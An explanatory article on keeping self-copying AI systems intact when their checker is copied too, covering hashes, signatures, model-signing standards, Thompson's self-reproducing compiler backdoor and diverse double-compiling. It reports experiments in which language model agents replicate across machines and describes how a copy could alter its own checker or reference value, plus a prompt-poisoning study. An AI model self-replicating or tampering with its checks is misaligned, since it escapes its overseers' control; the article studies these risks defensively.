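# Integrity checking for self-copying AI systems when the checker is also copied

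## What an AI system copies, and how its checker can fail

Integrity checking means confirming that data has not changed since someone last vouched for it. Backup programs, app stores and operating systems do this routinely, mostly by comparing a file with a short record made earlier. The task is harder for a self-copying AI system, which can produce a working copy of itself on other hardware, by itself or on instruction. Such a system may also copy its checker, the code or device that decides whether a copy is acceptable. A fault in the checker can then pass to every descendant, leaving none with a sound checker to detect it.

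Computer security has partial remedies, such as digital signatures, independently made checkers, trusted hardware and error-correcting codes. Living cells have a similar problem, since the enzymes that proofread DNA are encoded in DNA. The problem is recent in AI. Researchers have got language models to copy themselves between machines in controlled experiments, but they counted a copy as a success if it ran, whether or not it was exact.

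### The parts of a copied system

Language models differ from one another mostly in their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. The weight files can be very large. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a size of about 119 GB for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

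A model's weights need inference software, which loads them into memory and computes an output from each input. To act as an agent, the model also needs a scaffold, or harness, which consists of an ordinary program, prompts and tools. The scaffold gives the model a task, then runs the commands the model writes and feeds back the results until the task ends. A robot also needs a controller, the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The controller may be a neural network with its own weights or a conventional program tuned to one particular body.

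A self-copying language model agent needs weights, inference software, scaffold and prompt at the destination, but it does not have to carry them all there. In most of the successful runs that Air and colleagues describe, the agent sent the weights directly from the old machine to the new one. In a smaller fraction, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, without anyone having suggested it. A child that gets its weights from its parent also gets any damage to the parent's file. Downloading the weights avoids that damage but makes the child depend on the repository. An agent that only calls a model on a company's server can copy just a few text files, without weights or inference software. A self-copying robot does have to carry its controller, which will suit the child only if the child has a very similar body.

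### Integrity, safety and likeness

The payload is everything in a copy that the checker has to check. Its reference value is the record of what it should be, and the payload has integrity if nothing has altered it, by accident or on purpose, since someone fixed that value. A payload can have integrity without being safe, since a perfect copy of a harmful system has full integrity. Damage can also make a harmful system harmless by making it useless. Someone has to judge whether what the original does is safe before fixing the reference value, because every later check only compares the copy with that value.

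In a bit-identical copy, every bit matches the original. A 119 GB file has about 950 billion bits. If each bit has an independent chance *p* of flipping during copying, a file of *n* bits arrives unchanged with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*). If *p* is one in a trillion, a value chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured, the 119 GB file has about a 39% chance of being bit-identical after one copy and about a 6% chance after three successive copies with no check in between.

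The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, a flip in the last bit changes a weight of 0.02 by about 0.0001, which will probably make no visible difference. A flip in the top bit of the exponent turns the same weight into a number with 37 digits.

Under a looser standard, copies need only behave alike. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, changes nearly every stored number, but the model can still answer in much the same way. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion weights. It took up 768 MB, where 16 bits per weight would need about 2 GB. Comparing bits would reject such a copy, though comparing behaviour may accept it. A behavioural test covers only the questions the tester chose, so a copy that goes wrong only on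 a rare, untested input will pass. Even bit-identical copies can answer the same question differently, because inference software commonly picks words partly at random.

A copy can be changed by accident or deliberately. Accidental errors include flipped bits, truncated transfers and botched installations. Air and colleagues found that runs which failed late usually did so because a transfer timed out or because the agent filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. A random bit flip is equally likely to hit any bit, so larger files are hit more often. If a checker occupies 10 kilobytes beside 119 GB of weights, about one flip in twelve million will hit the checker. Someone who deliberately alters the payload and wants it to pass the check has a reason to alter the checker or the reference value too. An agent that can edit its own files could do this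 without outside help.

### A package that carries its own checker

A small example makes the possible failures easier to follow. Take a package with three things in it:

- a payload of five numbers, 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, standing in for the weights and scaffold
- a reference value, 14, which is their sum
- a checker, a short program that adds up the payload and returns "accept" if the total equals the reference value and "reject" if it does not

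A sum is a poor record because other numbers, such as 3, 1, 5, 0, 5, also add up to 14. Real systems use a hash, a short fixed-length number computed from a file, which almost certainly changes if the file changes. The parent copies all three parts, and the new copy must run the checker it received and get an "accept" before making its own copies.

| What goes wrong | Payload | Reference value | Result | Does the fault pass on? |
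|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | accept | no fault |
| Damage to the payload | 3, 1, 9, 1, 5 | 14 | reject | no |
| Checker accepts everything | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | accept | yes, and so do later payload faults |
| Payload and reference value change to match | 3, 1, 9, 1, 5 | 19 | accept | yes |
| Checker rejects everything | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | reject | no, this copy has no descendants |

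People build checkers to catch damage to the payload. When the 4 has become a 9, the total is 19, which doesn't match the expected one, so the copy stops. The parent still has a sound package and can try again, so only one copy is wasted.

Now suppose that an error has replaced the comparison in the checker with an instruction that always returns "accept". The payload is still 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, so the copy works normally and its behaviour does not reveal the fault. Its descendants inherit the faulty checker. Some generations later, the 4 becomes a 9 in one of them, and the checker accepts the payload even though the total no longer matches. From then on, that line of copies can accumulate any damage that leaves it able to copy. Adding the checker's own code to the payload does not fix this, because the faulty checker is still responsible for the comparison. If the parent ran its checker on the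 child before releasing it, this would expose an error made while copying the checker, but not a fault in the parent's own checker.

If the payload and the reference value change to match each other, the checker works correctly but still accepts the altered payload. It adds 3, 1, 9, 1 and 5, gets 19, finds 19 on record and accepts, and every descendant's checker will do the same. With a modern hash, chance would almost never produce such a match. Someone may have changed both on purpose. A program can also cause the match accidentally if it computes a new reference value from the payload at each copying instead of passing on the old one, which makes any earlier damage part of the new standard. Digital signatures are the usual defense against a forged reference value.

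A checker that rejects everything prevents its copy from reproducing, even though the payload is sound, so the fault is not passed on. If other copies exist, only that branch ends, but if the faulty package is the only one, copying stops altogether. The failure is noticeable at once, unlike that of a checker that accepts everything.

Checkers that reject too much therefore drop out of the population, while those that accept too much keep being copied. Over a long line of unsupervised copies, lenient checkers would tend to accumulate, even if chance produced both kinds equally often.

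### Self-copying in experiments

Pan and colleagues did the best-known early work. According to Air and colleagues, Pan's group reported in 2025 that an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of trials when it had direct access to the destination machine. A trial counted as a success if it produced a live copy running separately from the original. Air and colleagues say no work before their own had shown a copy gaining access to a further machine by itself and repeating the process there.

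Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published its own experiments in May 2026. The agents had to set up a complete working model on a second machine, which the researchers had prepared without defensive layers. The table gives the results for the first copy, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model doing the copying | Whose weights it copied | Runs without refusal | Runs that produced an answering copy |
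|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 36 | 12 (33%) |

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so its 9 successes are 7% of all attempts, or 19% if refusals are excluded. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 81%, but it was copying a different model. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they installed another company's model. Their scores measure how well they can set up a copy of a model, not whether they can copy themselves. That skill has grown quickly. On the same task, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 6%, and GPT-5, released that August, scored 0%.

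The longest chain had three successive copies. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B once, with a single prompt, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy produced one in Finland, and the Finnish copy produced one in India, all within 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, with the last copy still working. This was one demonstration, so it doesn't provide a success rate. In a separate series, the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had success rates of 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. Each stage used a different kind of target, however, so the decline doesn't show that damage builds up from copy to copy.

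A run counted as successful when the replica answered requests. That test catches gross failures. With Claude Opus 4.5, the inference program started on the new machine in 26 runs, but the model responded in only 6 of them. However, the test did not require the copied weights to match the original's, so a replica with thousands of slightly altered weights could well have passed. The agents also gave each replica different folder paths, startup scripts and configuration formats. A checker that required a bit-identical package would therefore have rejected working copies, and one that examined only the weights would have missed changes to the scaffold.

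The setup even included a rudimentary copied checker. The agent that installed a replica also tested whether it responded. In the three-copy chain, each new machine received the original prompt, so each generation inherited any verification instructions in it from the one before.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, put the check outside the copied system in its October 2026 experiment. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. In the main test, which used eight emulated Android devices, GLM-5.2 got a model running on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the other, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*. 林 (2026), in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*, explains that a device counted once it served a model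 and passed a check, which the test system made before launching the next agent. A faulty copy therefore could not approve itself. However, the check tested whether the service worked and did not verify the copy's integrity. The results also count devices rather than generations of copies. One copy can install several others, so eight devices need not mean eight successive copies.

林 adds that GLM-5.2 gave its directions from an outside server and installed a different, much smaller model, Llama3.1-8B. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) hold that an experiment steered from elsewhere does not show self-replication. They are right on a strict definition, because GLM-5.2 never copied itself. Zhou and Freeman do not claim otherwise. Saxton quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" and notes that they call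 the results an upper bound, because the tests left out protections that a real device might have.

None of the three smaller models in the same trial, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-Coder-Next, got a device that counted as a success. Zhou and Freeman say that models with 30 billion parameters (individual weights) or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. They project that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate. 林 points out that this projection is based on a general index of model ability, so it relates only indirectly to copying.

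Two side experiments complicate the idea of a single payload with a single reference value. In one, the researchers spread a 26-billion-parameter model by hand over 15 cheap television boxes, each holding a part of it, and got 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. A checker for such a system would have to cover 15 partial payloads, any one of which could spoil the output. In the other, agents left notes on their failed attempts for later agents. Over six generations of Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate at setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, as 量子位 reports. Only the notes changed between generations, as intended, and the weights stayed the same. A checker whose reference value was fixed at the start and covered the notes would therefore have rejected every improved generation.

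The UK's AI Security Institute uses a more demanding test of a copy. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a task called Recursive Replication, in which an agent must copy itself across a network and the copies must then be able to do the same. A copy whose checker accepts everything would pass this task, but a copy that obeys a checker that rejects everything would fail.

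## Checksums, hashes and digital signatures

The sum in the package example is a checksum, a short number that a program computes from data by a fixed formula so that a later reader can tell whether the data has changed. Checksums are good at catching accidental changes. CRC-32, a common 32-bit checksum, misses heavy random damage only about once in four billion times. But checksums offer little protection against deliberate tampering. Suppose the example multiplies each number by its position before adding, so that 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 gives 3 + 2 + 12 + 4 + 25 = 46. The total for 3, 1, 5, 0, 5 is now 45, so this formula catches a change that the plain sum missed. Anyone who knows the formula, however, can find other numbers that also total 46, such as 5, 0, 4, 1, 5.

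SHA-256, a cryptographic hash commonly used for models, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with a given hash, and trying files at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a 78-digit number. But anyone can compute a hash, so someone who can replace both the file and its recorded hash can make the two match.

A message authentication code (MAC) depends on a secret key as well as the data, so someone without the key cannot compute the right code for altered data. But the checker needs the same key, so anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one. If a self-copying system carried its MAC key along, every descendant could compute a valid MAC for an altered payload, and so could anyone who read one descendant's files.

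The signer creates a digital signature with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but they can't use that key to create new signatures.

| Record | Key needed to check it | Chance damage | Deliberate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | none | detects nearly all | easy to evade |
| Cryptographic hash | none | detects | detects, if the intruder cannot replace the recorded hash |
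| MAC | the secret key | detects | detects, if the intruder lacks the secret key |
| Digital signature | the public key | detects | detects, if the intruder lacks the private key and cannot replace the public one |

In a small example of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, the public key is a modulus of 33 and an exponent of 3, and the private key is another exponent, 7. To sign the reference value 14, the signer raises it to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 20. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 20 to get 8,000, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33. To forge a signature for 19, an attacker needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 19. Trying every number up to 33 quickly finds 13, but real moduli have 600 digits or more, which makes such a search impractical. Real schemes also sign a padded hash of the value instead of the value itself.

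### Signing and verifying a model

A model usually consists of several files: the weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing them all together. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry body. The procedure, which CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out in more detail on behalf of the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, goes as follows:

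1. The signer computes a hash of each file.
2. The signer lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same list always produces the same bytes.
3. The signer signs the manifest with the private key and stores the signature in a separate file beside the model.
4. The recipient verifies the signature with the public key and confirms that it belongs to a signer whom the recipient has decided to accept.
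5. The recipient hashes the files again and compares each result with the manifest. A single mismatch is enough to reject the model.

The manifest is the reference value, and the program that performs the last two steps is the checker. CoSAI prefers one signed manifest to a separate signature for each file, because separately signed files can become inconsistent with one another. It also advises signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could alter it between training and publication. Verification should happen as late as possible, according to CoSAI, ideally just before the model is loaded from disk into memory. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so its signatures cannot be used to detect changes made before signing.

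Hashing a large model need not add much time to its download. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) timed two ways of hashing 140 GB of data, the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Hashing the data as it downloaded changed the total time by less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash faster than the data arrived. Reading the data back from disk to hash it after the download added 53% to a 37-minute download.

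### The copied package with a signature

With a signature added, the package from the earlier example can now contain the payload, the reference value 14, the signature 20, the public key with modulus 33, and a checker. The checker accepts the package if the payload adds up to the reference value and the signature is valid for that value.

| What goes wrong | Payload total | Reference value | Signature | Key | Result |
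|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the payload | 19 | 14 | 20 | 33 | reject |
| Checker accepts everything | any | 14 | 20 | 33 | accept |
| Payload and reference value change to match | 19 | 19 | 20 | 33 | reject |
| Checker rejects everything | 14 | 14 | 20 | 33 | reject |
| Signature and key change too | 19 | 19 | 24 | 55 | accept |

The signature fixes only one of the four original failures, the one in which the payload and reference value change together and still match. It works even when the change is accidental. For example, a program that computes a new reference value each time it makes a copy has no private key to sign that value. The signature doesn't change how the faulty checkers behave.

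The last row shows a new failure, in which an intruder has made their own pair of keys with modulus 55 and used it to sign 19. The checker cubes the signature, 24, to get 13,824, divides by 55 and finds the expected remainder of 19. The original public key was safe to include in the package because copying it reveals no secret. But anyone who can write to the package can replace that key, or simply replace the checker.

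### Finding a key outside the copy

The published solutions keep part of the check out of reach of anyone who can alter the package. In one, the receiving machine verifies the package with a checker and key it already has. Kliukovkin has proposed this for KServe, a widely used system for running models on groups of servers. The operator's settings would contain the expected hash or the name of an accepted signer, and KServe's downloader would check the files as they arrived. The proposal was still under review when he described it.

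In strict mode, Kliukovkin's checker would refuse to start the model if a hash did not match, the signature was missing, or the checker itself crashed. If the checker accepted a missing signature, someone who controlled the storage could get an altered model through by deleting its signature. In strict mode, deleting the signature would instead stop the model from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the better of the two failures. A milder mode, meant for a transition period, gives a warning and starts the model anyway. In a line of self-copying systems, a checker that only warned would let faults through like one that accepts everything, unless someone read the warnings.

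Kliukovkin's design assumes that the receiving machine and its operator are trustworthy, so it would help with a self-copying system only if someone else had prepared the destination. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the agent itself installed the model software on the new machine, and any checker it brought along would have been part of the copy.

Certificate authorities address the separate problem of establishing who owns a public key. An authority signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a certain person or company, so a verifier that holds the authority's key can check signatures from signers it has no record of. The authority's key then becomes a root of trust, meaning that the system relies on it and nothing else checks it. If that key is included in the package, an intruder can replace it like any other.

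*Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a free signing service that combines certificates with ordinary account log-ins and a public record. When the signer logs in, Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to the account. The certificate soon expires, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. Sigstore also enters the signature in a transparency log, a public list that is only ever added to. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. Changing an old entry would change the final hash, which outside observers can compare with the one they saved. Proving that a particular entry is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 hashes.

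If a forged signature is entered in the log, the real owner of the account can notice it if they check, but nothing prevents anyone from using it. Verifying this way also requires access to Sigstore's public services. For machines without an internet connection, Kliukovkin's design falls back on keys or certificates the operator installed beforehand.

### Stolen keys and old versions

Anyone who steals a signing key can produce valid signatures. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a similar weakness in registries, the public libraries from which programmers download code. Some registries sign whatever an account holder uploads, so a release uploaded with a stolen access token is signed just like a genuine one.

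Old versions are harder to rule out because their signatures are genuine. Kliukovkin points out that if a checker verifies only who signed a model, someone who controls the storage can supply an earlier model with a known flaw, or a different model from the same developer. His design therefore also checks the model's name and its version, if it has one.

The Update Framework, a published design for software updates, deals with both problems by dividing the signing among several keys:

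- Root keys sign the list of valid keys. Their holders keep them offline in hardware and use them about once a year.
- The targets key signs the list of files and their hashes.
- The snapshot key signs a statement of which version is current.
- The timestamp key signs a short-lived confirmation that this statement is still fresh. It is the only one that has to be online.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, describes an intruder who breaks into the server and steals the timestamp key. The intruder can confirm that the existing version is current but cannot add a file or change a hash. The intruder also cannot get clients, the programs that download updates, to accept an older version, because they accept only increasing version numbers. The intruder can withhold updates, but only until the last timestamp expires. If a lesser key is stolen, the holders of the root keys can revoke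 it by signing a new list of keys that leaves it out.

These protections depend on what the checker has stored and what it can contact. A copy without a network connection can't fetch a new timestamp, so its checker must either stop accepting models when the old timestamp expires or ignore the expiry date. A new copy has no version number to compare with unless its parent passed one on, and that number could change like any other part of the package.

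### Who signs models and who checks them

Few people signed models in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found signatures on about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes that users uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023, and 76.1% of those signatures were invalid. On Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, publishers signed 97.1% of files.

Standard tools for signing models arrived in 2025. In April, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a model-signing library, which it had developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer through OpenSSF. The OMS format followed in June. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has put an OMS signature on every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, making NGC the first large model hub to sign models at scale.

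OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that requires less work from developers. In it, Kaggle, Google's data science site, automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account identity, and later shows visitors whether the signature is valid. The signature ties the model to an account but doesn't show who trained it, and an intruder who took over the account could also get a model signed.

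Of the model hubs that *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) examined, only Hugging Face had active, documented security measures. It scanned uploads for malware, exposed passwords and dangerous code in pickle files, which can run programs when opened. PyTorch Hub had no protections of its own. A scanner can catch the kinds of harmful content it recognises, but a model with altered weights could pass.

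Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that producers such as NVIDIA were signing models, but that people still had to check those signatures manually when a server downloaded a model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that people commonly sign the weights or the packaged program but not the templates and settings, which they treat as freely editable. The attack it describes would fail if the developer signed everything and the user verified everything at the time of use, but the paper calls this rare on open model hubs. For a self-copying agent, the unsigned part could include the prompt and the scaffold.

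### What a valid signature leaves open

A bad model can carry a valid signature. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition package. Nesbitt recounts that the first malicious releases came through the project's own release process, with valid signed statements of their origin. A later batch, which the attackers uploaded with a leaked token, had no such statements. That difference helped investigators sort the releases afterwards, but a user who checked the statements on the first batch would have accepted it.

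*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) measured the same effect among AI agents that pass work to one another. A coordinating agent extracted a task's requirements into a manifest, which the system signed for the agents that followed. The researchers inserted a misleading line into what the coordinator read. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, this raised the share of runs that ended in an unsafe action from 11.1% to 63.9%. In all 23 unsafe runs with the inserted line, the manifest was already wrong before signing. The paper concludes that someone must authenticate the requirements at their source or check the manifest before signing it.

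A file can also change between the check and its use. Kliukovkin's design verifies the model once, when the server starts, and then leaves the files in storage that other programs on the same server may share, so those programs could alter them. If only the model program restarts, it reads the files again without a new check. The design reduces this risk by giving the model program read-only access, but Kliukovkin does not claim that this eliminates the risk. Verifying a file also does not detect errors that arise later in the machine's memory.

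Converting a model's weights changes their hashes, so a hash check fails even when the conversion is harmless. Most people who run open models on their own computers use quantised copies, usually made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature covers only the original weights, so it can't be used to check these copies. The person who made a copy could sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that this would prove only who made it. A dishonest converter could also sign a model they had tampered with.

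To connect the copy to the original, a verifier has to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained a model file, none recorded enough about how the conversion program had been built for a verifier to repeat the conversion from the record alone. The build matters because some processors multiply and add in one operation, which rounds once, while others use two operations and round twice. When two possible scales for a group of weights are almost equally good, that small difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore which numbers it stores.

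The files can still be reproducible. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not recreate any of the 4-bit files from the published descriptions alone. When they added the exact format of each part of the model and one compiler setting, they recreated seven of eight files bit for bit on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. The compiler setting had almost no effect on quality in the one model they tested for it. A verifier that tolerated small differences could miss some tampering. Even an exact match shows only that the conversion was faithful, so any fault in the original will also be in the copy.

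If a self-copying system shrank its weights to fit a smaller machine, or fine-tuned its copies, the original signature would no longer match the new weights. CoSAI recommends a new signature after each such change, linked to the earlier ones. Someone has to hold the key for signing, and if the system holds it, the system can validly sign any altered version of itself.

### Programs that check their own code

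Fred Cohen, who published some of the first research on computer viruses in 1984, proposed a way for programs to defend themselves on machines with no built-in protection. In *A Complexity Based Corruption Detection Mechanism* (1985), he proposed that each program carry tests that compare its own code with a cryptographic checksum. He suggested making the checksum with a public-key scheme such as RSA and then destroying the private key, so that nobody could make a valid checksum for an altered program. Many differently written tests, scattered through the code, would be hard for an intruder to find and remove.

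Cohen saw that the position of the tests was a weakness. Tests are easy to find if they are in a standard place, but if they are placed unpredictably, they may be in parts of the program that seldom run, so corruption can spread before a test detects it.

Cohen also found a problem with having programs check each other. Suppose programs A and B each store a checksum of the other, and both may legitimately change. Updating A makes B's record out of date. Correcting that record changes B, so A needs a new record, which changes A again. The process stops only if some change leaves the checksum unchanged, but a checksum that often missed legitimate changes would also miss harmful ones. He concluded that programs can check one another in a loop only if they never change. If all of them can change, one program must be at the top and test itself.

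Cohen admitted that enough corruption can always prevent a self-test from detecting it. He expected corruption on that scale to stop the program from working, so the user would notice anyway. A checker corrupted into accepting everything is an exception, because the rest of the program still works normally. By the end of the 1980s, Cohen and others were using integrity shells, which check a program from outside just before it runs.

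Self-checking came back in the early 2000s as a way to prevent software tampering. *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, Van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2004) cites two systems from 2002, one by Chang and Atallah and one by Horne and colleagues. Self-checking appealed partly because a program might verify itself without relying on anything around it, and a compiler could add the checks automatically. The paper, which appeared at a security conference in 2005, showed that on many modern processors an attacker can alter such a program without any of its self-checks detecting the change.

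Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger responded in December 2005 with a method that uses self-modifying code to strengthen self-checks, according to the University of Wisconsin's *Software Tamper Resistance Paper Appeared at ACSAC 2005* (2005). The original finding still matters for copied checkers, because a self-copying system that relies on self-checks depends on every machine it reaches to run them as written. Cohen had raised a different possibility in 1985, writing that his techniques might be able to remove all the remaining problems if even a very small part of the system were safe from corruption.

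## Checking a copy with a second, independently made tool

A program that checks itself cannot reveal a fault in its own comparison. A tool that other people made separately might, because it is unlikely to have the same fault. Computer scientists have studied this kind of check most closely in compilers, which translate the source code people write into the machine code a processor runs. Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use each version to compile the next. A compiler made this way can inherit a fault from the version that compiled it, and nobody can find that fault in the new compiler's source code.

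### How a compiler passes on a hidden change

Ken Thompson explained the problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He gave a harmless example from the C language, in which programmers write \n for a new line and the compiler replaces it with the number that stands for a new line. The compiler's own source code can also use \n instead of that number, because the older compiler that translates it already has the number in its machine code.

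To add the symbol \v, a vertical tab, a programmer first has to write its character code, 11, into the compiler's source code. Once this code has been compiled, the programmer can replace the 11 with \v. The source code then no longer contains the 11, but every later compiler gets it from the compiler that built it.

A harmful change can persist in the same way. In Thompson's example, the altered compiler added a secret password to the program that logs users in. It also reinserted both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself, so they no longer had to appear in the source code. Someone could read that code, find nothing wrong, and still get an altered compiler when they recompiled it.

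In a 1974 Air Force security evaluation of Multics, an early operating system for shared computers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell pointed out that a hidden change in the compiler for the PL/I language could survive recompilation, because the compiler was itself written in PL/I. Thompson read about the idea in their report, which he later could not identify, and tried it. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) reports that another group at Bell Labs used his altered compiler and never noticed the change, though the compiler did not get outside the company.

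The altered compiler is the clearest published case of a corrupted checker reproducing itself. In the package of five numbers, the checker that accepted everything spread because each parent copied its bits. Building a new checker from clean source code could have removed that fault, but this doesn't work with an altered compiler, because the compiler does the building. An altered compiler can also change the tools people would use to look for the alteration. Wheeler notes that Thompson's version tampered with the disassembler, which displays machine code in readable form, to hide the alteration.

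### Compiling twice

In 1998 Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested in a short mailing-list message that a second compiler could expose such a change. David Wheeler, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, worked out the details, named the method diverse double-compiling and gave the first public demonstration in 2005. In its simplest form it goes as follows:

1. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the suspect itself and confirms that the result is identical to the suspect. This is a control, which shows that the build is repeatable.
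2. The tester compiles the same source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
3. The tester uses the program from step 2 to compile the source code once more.
4. The tester compares the result of step 3 with the suspect, bit for bit.

The programs from steps 2 and 3 normally look quite different because two compilers rarely produce the same machine instructions, just as two translators rarely choose the same words. Suppose the suspect's source code describes a compiler that produces machine code in style A, while the second compiler produces it in style B.

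| Program | If the suspect is sound | If the suspect has a hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect | sound, in style A | altered, in style A |
| Step 1: suspect compiles its source | sound, in style A | altered, in style A |
| Step 2: second compiler compiles that source | sound, in style B | sound, in style B |
| Step 3: result of step 2 compiles the source | sound, in style A | sound, in style A |
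| Step 4: comparison with the suspect | identical | different |

The program from step 2 is in style B because the second compiler produced it. But it behaves as the suspect's source code specifies, so its own output is in style A. If the suspect is sound, it follows the same source code and must give the same output from the same input. An altered suspect passes step 1 because it reinserts its change, but it is not used in steps 2 and 3, so it cannot affect their result.

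Some compilers are built with a different compiler, called the parent, which is perhaps an older version. In that case, the tester compiles the parent's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the suspect compiler's source code.

### What the proof assumes

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, his doctoral dissertation, gives a formal proof of the method. Its main assumptions, in plain terms, are these:

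- The second compiler, the machines, the comparison program and the means of obtaining the files contain no hidden change that affects this test.
- The second compiler gives every construct in the source code the meaning that the source code requires.
- The compiler that the source code describes is deterministic, so it always produces the same output from the same input.
- The tester controls everything else that could affect the output, such as settings, libraries and recorded times.

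Given such assumptions, Wheeler proves that a match in the last step means that the suspect's machine code corresponds to its source code. He also proves that a sound compiler will always match under normal conditions, so a mismatch means that the suspect is corrupt or some other assumption is false. In a third proof, he shows that if the tester knows which compiler built the suspect's parent, one condition of the second proof follows from others that may be easier to verify.

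The second compiler can be slow, lack most features and run on a different kind of processor, as long as it can compile this one piece of source code. It may even contain hidden changes aimed at other programs. If it has an error that affects the test, the final comparison will probably fail, which wastes the tester's time but does not let a corrupt compiler through. A corrupt compiler would pass only if something in the test reproduced the same hidden change.

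Wheeler considers whether people should use the second compiler for everything. It is slow and lacks features, and everyone would then depend on it alone, so an intruder would only need to corrupt that one compiler. If people use it instead as a check, the intruder has to corrupt both compilers and the processes that produce them.

### What the tests found

Wheeler first tried the method on the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), using GCC, a large and widely used compiler, as the second compiler. The results did not match. After much work, he traced the difference to two defects in tcc. It mishandled the sign of some numbers shortened to 8 bits, which made it write certain instructions in a longer form than necessary. It also stored some 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes and left whatever was already in memory in the other two. Neither defect normally changed how the compiled programs behaved. Once Wheeler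 had worked around them, the two results were identical.

The dissertation extends the tests to GCC itself, to a small Lisp compiler and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The corrupted compiler's machine code differed markedly from that of a sound one. GCC took the most effort, and Wheeler credits a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, with helping to find out why several attempts failed when they should have worked. The tests show that the method can work on an industrial-size compiler. They also show that a mismatch can easily have an innocent cause, so it justifies investigation but does not prove tampering.

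A match shows that the machine code contains nothing hidden from someone who reads the source code. Harmful source code will also produce a match, so someone still has to read the source code. Wheeler also recommends repeating the test on every release, because a harmful change that was in the source code of only one version could persist in the machine code of later ones.

### How independent the second tool must be

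Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson examined the idea of running several versions of a program together and accepting the majority's answer. They had different developers write programs to the same specification, then ran the programs on a million inputs. When one program failed on an input, another was more likely than chance to fail on it too. Wheeler suggests that this could happen when part of a specification is unusually complex and several people get it wrong.

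Even a small overlap between two checkers' mistakes makes them much more likely to miss the same fault. Suppose each checker misses one fault in a thousand. If their misses are independent, both will miss about one fault in a million. If a tenth of each checker's misses come from mistakes they share, both will miss about one fault in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as many.

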